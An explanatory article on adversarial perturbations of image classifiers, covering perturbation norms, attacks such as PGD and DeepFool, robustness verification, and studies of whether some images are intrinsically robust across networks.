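# Whether some images are intrinsically robust to adversarial perturbation, and what that means for robustness training

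## What it means for an image to be robust

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. A training procedure adjusts the weights using many labelled examples. These networks do well on ordinary pictures but can fail under an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to the input chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, contains the best-known example. Their network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

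An invisible change to one photograph can flip a network's prediction, while another photograph keeps its label under a much larger change. Some images keep their labels when attacked on several networks, none of them trained for robustness. These images may be intrinsically robust. If so, robustness training may contribute less than it appears to on the images it seems to protect, and there may be other images that no training can make robust. Otherwise, the explanation must lie in the models. Researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "robust" to mean several different things.

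### Norms and budgets

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes, are in colour and 32 pixels square, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image x to get x′ = x + δ.

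Most work in the field measures the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single number. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a maximum norm of about 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 makes both norms equal 1. The second change is about thirty times larger than the first by the maximum norm but smaller by the Euclidean norm, so a claim of robustness means little unless the norm is specified.

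The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. The inputs within ε of x form the ball around x, though under the maximum norm this "ball" is a box, because each number can change by up to ε independently of the others. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 under the maximum norm, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value. This budget is a convention, not the limit of human eyesight. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognised perturbed pictures as perturbed most of the time at budgets of 4/255 and above, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

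Goodfellow and colleagues explained that changes this small can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. If an attacker changes every input by ε, each in the direction its weight makes harmful, the sum shifts by ε times the total of the absolute weights. That total grows with the number of inputs, but the maximum norm of the change stays at ε. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average absolute weight.

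### The smallest change that works

The minimum perturbation size for an image and a classifier is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. Many papers call it the image's robust radius. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as this size. An image is robust at budget ε for a classifier if the classifier labels it correctly and the radius is greater than ε.

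A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the radius works. Let the weights be w = (3, 1) and the offset b = 0, and let the classifier answer "A" when w·x + b is positive and "B" when it is negative. Take two inputs whose true label is A:

- x = (0.2, 0.1) has the score 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7.
- x = (0.02, 0.01) has the score 0.07.

Both weights are positive, so the most damaging change under the maximum norm lowers both coordinates by ε, and the score falls by 3ε + ε = 4ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.7/4 = 0.175 for the first input and at ε = 0.07/4 = 0.0175 for the second. In general, this ε is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier gets both inputs right, but at ε = 0.1 an attacker can lower their scores to 0.3 and −0.33, so only the first input, (0.2, 0.1), is robust.

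Under the Euclidean norm, the divisor is the length of w, √10 or about 3.16, and the radii become roughly 0.22 and 0.022. The smallest change that reaches the boundary now goes straight towards it, moving the first number three times as far as the second. The two norms rank the images the same way in this example, but they may rank them differently with a deep network.

### Attacks and proofs

Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers bound the radius from above with attacks and from below with verifiers, as *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the answer. If it finds one of size r, the radius is at most r. If it finds none, either the radius is large or the search was poor. A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation up to size r changes the answer. If it succeeds, the radius is at least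 r.

Estimates of an image's robustness have depended heavily on how good the attack is. The DeepFool attack replaces the network near the image with a linear approximation, steps to the approximate boundary using the formula above, and repeats until the network's answer changes. In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool needed perturbations about a fifth the size of those from the older one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and about a tenth the size on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Relying on the older attack would have made those images seem far more robust than they were. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change either, because its search is greedy and may miss it.

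Something similar happened with early defences. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on perturbed handwritten digits and cut its error under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later attacks took many steps. The most common, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the picture in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and clips the result back into the ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, a survey by Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), reports that networks trained against one-step attacks remained vulnerable to multi-step ones.

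The same logic applies to a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. A better attack can only lower it, so it is an upper bound on the share that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share for which this has been proven, so it is a lower bound. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, place the true share between the two.

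A proof of robustness shows that the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels, stays positive at every point of the ball. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives two desirable properties of a verifier: it is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can certify every true one. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the margin with little computation, which proves the image is robust if the bound is positive but is inconclusive if it is negative. A complete verifier can determine whether the image is robust if it has enough time, but the problem is NP-hard, and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

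The cheapest incomplete method is interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity through the network, one layer at a time. Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden units, where relu(z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

- h1 = relu(x1 − x2)
- h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- margin = h1 − 0.5·h2 + 0.05

Let the image be x = (0.5, 0.2), with a margin of 0.25, and let ε = 0.1. Then x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. So h1 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and h2 between 0 and 0.4. The worst combination is the lowest h1 with the highest h2, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.05. Because this bound is negative, interval arithmetic doesn't prove that the image is robust.

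Yet the image is robust. Neither hidden unit's incoming sum drops below zero in this box, so the margin simplifies to 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.3. Its smallest value is +0.05, at (0.4, 0.3). Interval arithmetic does not account for the two hidden units sharing their inputs. It combines the lowest h1, which requires x1 = 0.4, with the highest h2, which requires x1 = 0.6, although no single input can have both values.

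Many complete verifiers recover the lost information by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Here one split is enough. Dividing the range of x1 at 0.48 and running interval arithmetic on each part gives lower bounds of 0.01 and 0.03. Both are positive, so this proves the image robust. Real verifiers more often split on whether a hidden unit is active or silent, and with many undecided units the number of cases grows very quickly.

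This small network also shows how lower and upper bounds bracket the radius. Interval arithmetic can prove robustness for any budget below about 0.083, and a weak attack that changes only x2 succeeds once the change exceeds about 0.167. The true radius is 0.125, which can be found with an attack that moves both inputs in their harmful directions.

In practice, verifiers often fail to prove that a robust image is robust. In 2018 Xiao and colleagues adversarially trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tried to verify it at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Given an hour per image, their verifier proved 19 of the first 100 test images robust. They then added a penalty on large weights during training and removed the smallest weights, which left the verifier with fewer variables. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%, but the verifier could now prove 89.13%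 of the test images robust, given two minutes for each. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect how hard a network is to analyse as much as how fragile it is.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since, but the gap has not closed. The winner of the 2026 verification contest combines fast linear bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound. The contest still needs a category for runs that time out or end in "unknown". These score zero, while a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, also had to rule on perturbed inputs so close to the decision boundary that rounding errors determine the network's answer. For an image whose radius almost exactly equals ε, "robust" can depend on the software. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network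 Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used verifiers to estimate the radius of individual images. Complete verification took so much computation on some networks for CIFAR and for traffic signs that it limited the precision of their results.

### Three ways to train a classifier

Standard training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, a measure of error, on the unperturbed training images. The objective does not include the points around each image, so any robustness that results is a by-product.

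The other two methods aim to minimize the highest loss anywhere in the ball around each training image. Computing this loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so both methods approximate it. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) describe one as approximating it from below and the other from above.

Adversarial training runs an attack on the model during training and reduces the loss on the perturbed images it finds. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so this loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove their robustness in reasonable time.

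Certified training reduces an upper bound, typically computed with interval arithmetic, on the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. If the bound for an image is low enough, it proves that the network is robust on that image. Networks trained this way are much easier to verify but usually less accurate on ordinary images. Newer methods recover some of that accuracy by combining the bound with the loss on attacked images.

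### Three meanings of "intrinsically robust"

A radius depends on both the image and the classifier. A writer who calls an image *intrinsically* robust is claiming something about the image that does not depend on one particular model, and might mean at least three different things.

In one sense, an image is robust if ordinary models happen to resist adversarial perturbations of it. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) call an image universally robust if, for every model in a stated collection, the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction is larger than a set threshold. The set of universally robust images therefore depends on the collection, and adding a model can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

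A writer may instead mean that some classifier could be right throughout the ball around the image, even if no one has trained such a classifier. This is a very weak claim about a single image, because a classifier could be right in one small region and very inaccurate elsewhere. It is more informative when made about a whole task and a stated class of classifiers. The task's intrinsic robustness limit is then the highest robust accuracy that any classifier in the class could reach.

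The remaining claim is that the true label is constant throughout the ball. This claim does not depend on any classifier. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the ball into perturbed images that keep their true label and those that lose it, as determined by an "oracle", which in practice is human judgement. The label is constant when no image in the ball loses it.

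An image can resist every attack on ordinary models, and some classifier can be right at every point of the ball around it, even though the true label changes inside the ball. Suppose an image is a single number between 0 and 1, and people read it as a "3" below 0.5 and as a "5" from 0.5 upwards. If perturbations can be as large as 0.1, the ball around the image 0.45 runs from 0.35 to 0.55, so the true label changes inside it. Now suppose every ordinary model switches from "3" to "5" at 0.7. These models all classify the whole ball as "3", so no attack can succeed and a verifier will certify the image. A classifier that switches at 0.5 is right at every point of the ball.

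Small perturbations can fool an ordinary model even when they don't change an image's true label. For example, if images are single numbers and every point within 0.1 of the image 0.3 is a "3", a model that switches to another label at 0.35 classifies 0.3 correctly but gets 0.36 wrong.

The toy case also exposes an ambiguity in what counts as a successful attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three tests in the literature, which compare the classifier's answer at the perturbed image with its own earlier answer, with the true label of the original, or with the true label of the perturbed image. Perturb 0.45 to 0.52, where the truth is "5", and the tests give opposite verdicts on the two classifiers:

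| Classifier | Answer at 0.52 | Differs from its earlier answer? | Differs from the original's true label? | Actually wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.7 | "3" | No | No | Yes |
| Switches at 0.5 | "5" | Yes | Yes | No |

The tests agree when the classifier is right about the original image and small changes never alter the true label. Otherwise they can disagree completely. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that even the true labelling can fail a test that requires the original label throughout the ball. Their most extreme example is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, whatever the input, so a perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of 100% on this test.

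Diochnos and colleagues, like Gourdeau and colleagues, prefer to compare the model's answer with the true label of the perturbed input. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that this version of robustness usually cannot be measured, because perturbed images come without labels. Benchmarks instead use the original image's label and assume that it still holds.

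That assumption can fail on real images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. They altered digits within that budget to try to change how people labeled them. People switched their label for 37% of the images made by an automated procedure and 88% of those the researchers made by hand. The model agreed with the human labels on only 60% of the automated set and 12% of the handmade one. For images like these, the proof of robustness is valid but guarantees that the model gives the wrong label.

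Perturbations also appear to invalidate some labels at 8/255, a far smaller budget than 0.4. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best adversarially trained model got wrong under attack, and asked three people and the language model GPT-4 to label the perturbed versions. They counted an image as still valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice; the others showed no clear object. The figure is rough because the panel was tiny and its human members belonged to the research team. It also doesn't count every image whose true label can change within the budget,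 because the attack was looking for the model's mistakes and nobody searched the balls around the other 7,371 images for points where the true label changes.

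## Images that resist attack without robustness training

If ordinary models agree about which images are robust, a large search should find images that resist attack on all of them. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) described such a search in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*. They used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and downloaded about 1,000 photographs per class from the photo-sharing site Flickr. All were from the previous two years, so few or none could also be in ImageNet, which dates from 2012.

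The first filter kept the 434,337 of the million photographs that three standard-trained networks, DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, all labelled correctly. The researchers then attacked these photographs on each network, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 (the maximum norm), or about 2.6 steps on the 255-step scale. Only 15,554 photographs, 3.6% of those attacked, were still labelled correctly by all three networks.

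The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). In its usual form, which Raina and Gales set out, it starts from a random point in the ball around the image. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Each step moves every value by a small amount α in the harmful direction and clips the result back into the ball:

x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x′))

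The older one-step attack computes the gradient once, at the original image, and jumps the whole distance ε.

A one-step attack can miss an adversarial example that an attack with smaller steps finds. Suppose that moving every pixel value a distance δ in its harmful direction changes the margin to |10δ − 0.5| − 0.1. The margin is 0.4 at the original image and is negative only when δ is between 0.04 and 0.06. With ε = 0.1, the one-step attack lands at δ = 0.1, where the margin is again 0.4, so it fails. PGD with steps of 0.025, starting at the original image for simplicity, brings the margin to 0.15 after one step and to −0.1 after two.

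### Do the survivors resist attack on other networks?

Surviving the filter is weak evidence by itself, because Pestana and colleagues chose these photographs after three attacks had failed on them, and some of those failures may have been luck. They then attacked a random third of the survivors on seven networks. Four of these networks had played no part in the selection, so they provide a fairer test. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network still labelled correctly under PGD.

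| Network | Used for selection? | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 100 | 55.5 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 99.8 | 43.9 | 17.5 |
| Inception-v3 | Yes | 87.2 | 64.5 | 42.9 |
| MNASNet | No | 57.9 | 23.6 | 8.6 |
| MobileNet | No | 55.4 | 23.2 | 8.4 |
| VGG-16 | No | 54.3 | 26.3 | 11.2 |
| ShuffleNet | No | 41.3 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

On a comparison set of less robust photographs, the same attack at 0.01 reduced all seven networks to 0% accuracy. On random samples of ImageNet photographs, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 kept at most 0.7% accuracy.

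About half of the photographs chosen without VGG-16 resist attack on VGG-16, while fewer than one in a hundred random ImageNet photographs do. Luck on the three selection networks can't explain that difference, because it would not carry over to a fourth. Some property of the photographs must therefore be responsible, at least among networks trained on the same data. But the table also shows how much selection inflated the result, with accuracy at 0.01 of 87% to 100% on the three selection networks and 41% to 58% on the other four.

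These percentages also limit how many photographs could be robust on all seven networks, because that number cannot exceed the number robust on ShuffleNet, the most fragile of the seven. At ε = 0.01, the limit is about 6,400 of the 15,554, or 1.5% of the photographs that entered the attack stage. At ε = 0.04, about ten steps on the 255-step scale, it is about 900, or 0.2%. These 15,554 photographs are more robust than the others, but the four networks not used to select them still mislabel 42% to 59% of them under PGD at ε = 0.01, and 89% to 94% at ε = 0.04.

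The surviving photographs are also unevenly spread across the 1,000 classes, 396 of which had none. The other 604 had an average of about 26 and a median of 7, so roughly 300 classes accounted for more than 85% of the set. Some of the apparent robustness of individual photographs may come from what they depict.

### How a measurement can exaggerate robustness

In the Flickr study, a weak attack made images look robust. ResNet-50 had 100% accuracy on the selected photographs under the one-step attack at ε = 0.04, but 17.5% under PGD at the same ε. For MobileNet, the figures were 85.9% and 8.4%.

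Pestana and colleagues do not report how many steps their PGD attack took. Since replacing one step with several lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, more steps or several random starts might lower it further. The Inception-v3 results hint at this, because accuracy in the later test at a budget of 0.01 was only 87.2%, even though every photograph in the set had survived PGD at that budget on the same network during selection. A change in settings or a different random start could explain the drop. The study's third attack, which looks for small perturbations under the Euclidean norm, is too weak to serve as a check. On four of the networks, it left accuracy at 67% to 78% even for the comparison photographs, while PGD had reduced accuracy on them to zero.

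PGD can also fail because the gradient does not point in a useful direction, a problem called masked or obfuscated gradients. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label, and its gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. If p rounds to 1, the rounding can distort the gradient or reduce it to zero, and the attack then moves in a poor direction or not at all. Some photographs may make every network extremely confident. Those images would survive PGD on every network and look universally robust, although a different attack might succeed.

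Two of the study's results suggest that hidden gradients are not the main explanation. First, PGD found working perturbations at ε = 0.04 for more than 80% of the selected photographs on ResNet-50, so the gradients on those photographs were usable. Second, the gap between ResNet-50's two highest scores overlapped heavily between robust and non-robust photographs, and many non-robust photographs had the larger gap, so extreme confidence doesn't distinguish the robust group. Hidden gradients could still explain the photographs that survive even at 0.04, because all three attacks in the study follow gradients.

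The comparison with ImageNet is also flawed because only the selected photographs had been screened for being easy to classify. The networks labelled just 70% to 76% of the random ImageNet samples correctly before any attack. Correcting for this changes little, since 0.7% of all the samples is still only about 1% of the correctly labelled ones.

The choice of photographs can also mislead people who test defences. Pestana and colleagues tested ResUpNet, a defence that cleans the brightness channel of a picture before the network classifies it. With PGD at 0.04 on ResNet-50, the defence brought accuracy to 79.2% on the selected photographs but only 6% on the comparison photographs. A test set with many naturally robust images would therefore make this defence look strong. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial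 Attacks* that the choice of starting images affects how often attacks succeed, how well they transfer between models and how large a perturbation they need. Robust accuracies are therefore hard to compare unless they were measured on the same images.

### Predicting which images are robust

If robustness is partly a property of the image, it should be predictable from the unperturbed image. Pestana and colleagues tried to predict it from simple measurements of texture. They converted each photograph to greyscale and counted how often each pair of grey levels occurs one, two or three pixels apart in four directions. For each distance and direction, they computed six properties, such as contrast and evenness, which gave 72 numbers per photograph. They then trained classifiers to separate the 15,554 robust photographs from an equal number of others, so guessing would be right half the time.

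The best of the simple classifiers, a random forest, was right 75.0% of the time. Its most useful measurement was dissimilarity, the average difference in grey level between neighbouring pixels. Photographs with low dissimilarity, which look smoother, were more likely to be robust. Neural networks fine-tuned on the same task were right about 88% of the time.

These results show that the unperturbed photograph contains information about its robustness on the three selection networks. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the robust photographs come disproportionately from a few hundred classes and a fine-tuned network could do well partly by recognising those classes. Classes are harder to recognise from the seventy-two texture statistics, although some have typical textures.

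In 2023, Raina and Gales took on the harder task of predicting robustness on a network that the predictor had no access to. They define universally attackable images as well as universally robust ones. An image is universally attackable if its smallest successful perturbation is below a strict threshold for every model in the collection. The threshold for robustness is much higher than that for attackability, so many images are neither.

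They worked with CIFAR-10 and with CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures in 100 classes. For each of three networks, a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, they measured how large a perturbation it took to change the network's classification of each image. They then trained a small detector for each network to estimate, from the network's internal representation of an image, the probability that the image is robust. To estimate the probability that an image is universally robust, they averaged the three outputs and raised the average to a power of at least 1. The power grows with the number of models because the set of universally robust images shrinks as models are added. They tested on new images and added a fourth network, a Wide ResNet.

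They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged images that are robust, and recall, the share of robust images that are flagged. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. The table compares their detector with a simpler rule that flags the images on which the three original networks are most confident.

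| Dataset | Method | F1 with the one-step attack, radius above 0.39 | F1 with PGD, radius above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Trained detector | 0.251 | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | Trained detector | 0.565 | 0.233 |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 0.074 | 0.006 |

The detector's F1 falls by more than half on CIFAR-100 and by four-fifths on CIFAR-10 when PGD replaces the one-step attack. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, because Raina and Gales also lowered the threshold from 0.39 to 0.10, changing which images count as robust and how many do. They also trained the detector only on results from the one-step attack.

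The original threshold of 0.39 is a reason to distrust the one-step attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a perturbation of 0.39 can move every value to within 0.11 of mid-grey, leaving only a faint trace of the picture. A network that kept its answer under all such changes would be extraordinary. It's much more likely that the attack's single step overshot, as in the example above.

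The F1 scores also show how rare universally robust images are under PGD. A detector that flags every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of images that are robust, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Raina and Gales report each detector at its best cut-off, and one possible cut-off flags every image, so no reported F1 can be lower than this. The confidence rule's F1 of 0.008 on CIFAR-10 therefore means that p is at most about 0.4%, or some 40 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100 the limit is about 30 images. The trained detector's F1 of 0.233 on CIFAR-100 is low, but far above what guessing could achieve with so few robust images.

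Fragile images are much easier to identify than robust ones. For universally attackable images under PGD, the detector's F1 was 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100, and the confidence rule scored nearly as high, at 0.754 and 0.871. Low confidence is a fairly good sign that an image is fragile, but robustness is hard to infer from high confidence, which fits the overlapping score gaps that Pestana and colleagues found.

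### Agreement between attacks

To test whether an image's rank depends on the attack, Raina and Gales ranked the images by the size of the perturbation each one needed under different attacks. The Spearman correlation between the one-step attack's ranking and those of five other attacks ranged from 0.820 to 0.951, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Besides PGD, the five included an attack designed to keep the perturbation's Euclidean norm small and another that changes only a few pixels, so the agreement doesn't depend on one way of measuring size.

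These correlations each compare two attacks on one network, so they do not show whether different networks rank images similarly. They also summarise the whole dataset. Two rankings can agree well on thousands of ordinary images and still disagree about the top 40, which are the ones that matter for universal robustness.

For text classifiers, even the agreement between attacks nearly disappears. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) studied film reviews and short social-media posts, using attacks that replace words while trying to preserve meaning. They measured the size of a change by how far it moved the text in a numerical representation of meaning. The rank correlation between two popular attacks, TextFooler and BAE, was between 0.026 and 0.165, depending on the model and dataset.

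On the film reviews, each of four attacks used alone changed the model's answer for 61% to 85% of the texts it had classified correctly. A researcher with only one attack would therefore have called 15% to 39% of these reviews robust, but only 2% to 4% resisted all four attacks.

Raina and Gales attribute the disagreement to the rules that each attack follows. One attack may swap a word only for a near synonym, while another accepts any replacement that a language model scores as plausible, so the two search different sets of changed texts. Image attacks that share a norm and a budget all search the same ball, so any disagreement between them comes from how well they search. The text results are therefore weak evidence against the existence of robust images. But they do suggest that an image robust to one kind of change, such as small shifts in pixel values, may not be robust to others, such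 as rotation or a printed patch.

More recent work finds that the effort an attack requires is also predictable. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, attacked a detector that locates pedestrians in street scenes. Their attacks try to make at least one detected person disappear from its output. Before attacking, they estimate how far the image must move for that to happen, using three quantities: the detector's margin g for a person, the slope b at which the margin falls in the steepest direction, and the curvature κ in that direction. After moving a distance r, the margin is approximately

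g − b·r + ½·κ·r²

Setting this to zero gives r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg)). With g = 1, b = 2 and κ = 1, the estimate is about 0.59. A straight-line approximation, which ignores curvature, gives 0.5. When an image contains several people, the estimate for the image is the smallest of their estimates, because the attack needs to remove only one person.

The rank correlation between this estimate and the number of steps PGD needed was 0.975 on one dataset and 0.922 on another. For a second attack, which targets the detector's scores for the presence of objects, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701. The hardest fifth of the images was also largely the same for both attacks, with overlaps of 71% and 80%, where chance would give 20%.

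The first result follows partly from the set-up, because PGD took steps of a fixed size and the number of steps therefore already roughly measures distance, which is what the formula estimates. The weaker correlation with the second attack is more informative because it suggests that the difficulty does not come only from the attack. But Xu and colleagues tested a single detector architecture, and their estimate uses that detector's slope and curvature. Their results therefore describe an image together with a model, and leave open whether the same images would be hard to attack with a different detector.

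### Proofs for standard-trained networks

A proof avoids the doubts about attacks, because it covers every perturbation in the ball. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned exact verification into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit computes z = relu(s). If s can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the program adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and imposes these conditions:

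- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s
- z ≤ u·a
- z ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces z to equal s, and a = 0 forces z to equal 0, so the conditions reproduce the unit exactly. The solver then searches the ball for an input with a negative margin. If it proves that none exists, the image is robust. A unit whose sum s cannot change sign within the ball does not need the variable a. Every other unit doubles the number of cases the solver may have to consider.

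This verifier is slow even on small networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, ran it on the first 100 MNIST test images with a network of 3,604 hidden units. At ε = 0.1 it took about 28 hours. Of the 88 images that the network labelled correctly, 69 were robust. DeepZ, a faster but incomplete method, proved only 56 of those robust, so an incomplete verifier can miss almost a fifth of the robust images. The network had received adversarial training, so these results are not evidence about standard training.

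Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, used the verifier DeepZ on networks with standard training. They proved a convolutional MNIST network, with 256 units in its last hidden layer, robust at ε = 0.02 on 297 of 500 random test images (59%). They proved a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, with 100 units in its last hidden layer, robust at ε = 0.2/255 on 255 of 500 images (51%). DeepZ is incomplete, meaning it can fail to verify images that are robust, so the true numbers may be higher.

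These are the firmest results available for ordinary networks, and they show that standard training leaves some images robust, and more than half of them at small enough budgets. Adversarial training raised the number of provably robust MNIST images to 410, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network had slightly fewer than the standard one, 235 against 255. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, and an image that the network already gets wrong can't count as robust. At so small a budget, the training may add too little protection to offset that loss.

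The CIFAR-10 result has little practical meaning, though, because its budget of 0.2/255 is only a fifth of one colour step. The usual budget of 8/255 is forty times larger. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so an attacker who has to save the picture in such a file could not change it at all within the smaller budget. The proof is still valid for the continuous inputs that a network can accept. The MNIST budget of 0.02 is about five steps, so it does allow changes that an ordinary file can store.

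Banerjee and colleagues reported that they could not verify standard-trained networks at the larger budgets they used for robustly trained ones (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10). A newer verifier appears to work at the larger MNIST budget. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) certified 60% of the images they tested at ε = 0.10 on a standard-trained MNIST network with two hidden layers. A common incomplete method, which approximates each hidden unit separately with straight-line bounds, certified none on the same network even at ε = 0.04. The new method adds constraints on the products of selected pairs of units, which preserve some of the information the units share.

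That 60% is surprisingly high for a network without robustness training, and it needs checking against a strong attack. Maleki and colleagues report attacks on their robustly trained networks but not on this one. If the figure is right, ordinary MNIST networks looked fragile partly because the verifiers were weak.

The choice of verifier made an even larger difference on one of the paper's convolutional networks for MNIST, which has about 0.8 million parameters. At ε = 0.010, the older verifier certified no images and the new one certified 86.67%. On a similar CIFAR-10 network with about 1.05 million parameters, the share rose from 2.00% to 41.02% at ε = 0.001, again far less than one colour step. The paper does not specify how these two networks were trained, so their results can't be used as evidence about standard training.

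Each of these proofs covers only one network. Showing that an image is universally robust would require a proof for every network in the collection, and the percentages for single networks don't show how many of the same images were proved robust on each. Large networks are also harder to verify. ResNet-50, one of the networks in the Flickr search, has about 25 million parameters, and Banerjee and colleagues noted in 2023 that the verifiers their method depends on did not scale to ImageNet networks. The photographs with the best evidence of robustness across several networks have therefore been tested only with attacks, while the images with proofs have them only for small networks and, on CIFAR-10, for budgets of less than one colour step.

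## The view that the geometry of the inputs sets the limit

Attacks and proofs on particular networks do not show whether a better network could protect more images. One family of theorems addresses this question by covering every classifier. In these theorems, an image is vulnerable at budget ε if it lies within ε of the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In many high-dimensional distributions, any region that holds a fixed share of the inputs, say 1%, lies close to almost all the others, whatever its shape and position. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If photographs followed such a distribution, every classifier with a 1% error rate would make a mistake very near almost every photograph, and the only defence would be to lower the error rate.

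### From an error region to a limit on robustness

Write μ(E) for the share of inputs that fall in a region E, and E(ε) for the expanded region, which contains every input within ε of E. The concentration function is

h(α, ε) = the smallest possible μ(E(ε)) among all regions E with μ(E) ≥ α

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define the intrinsic robustness limit as the highest robust accuracy among classifiers whose ordinary error is at least α. They count an attack as successful if the classifier gets the true label of the perturbed image wrong, the criterion that Diochnos and colleagues preferred. Attacks of any budget would fail against a classifier that made no errors, so the definition includes only imperfect ones.

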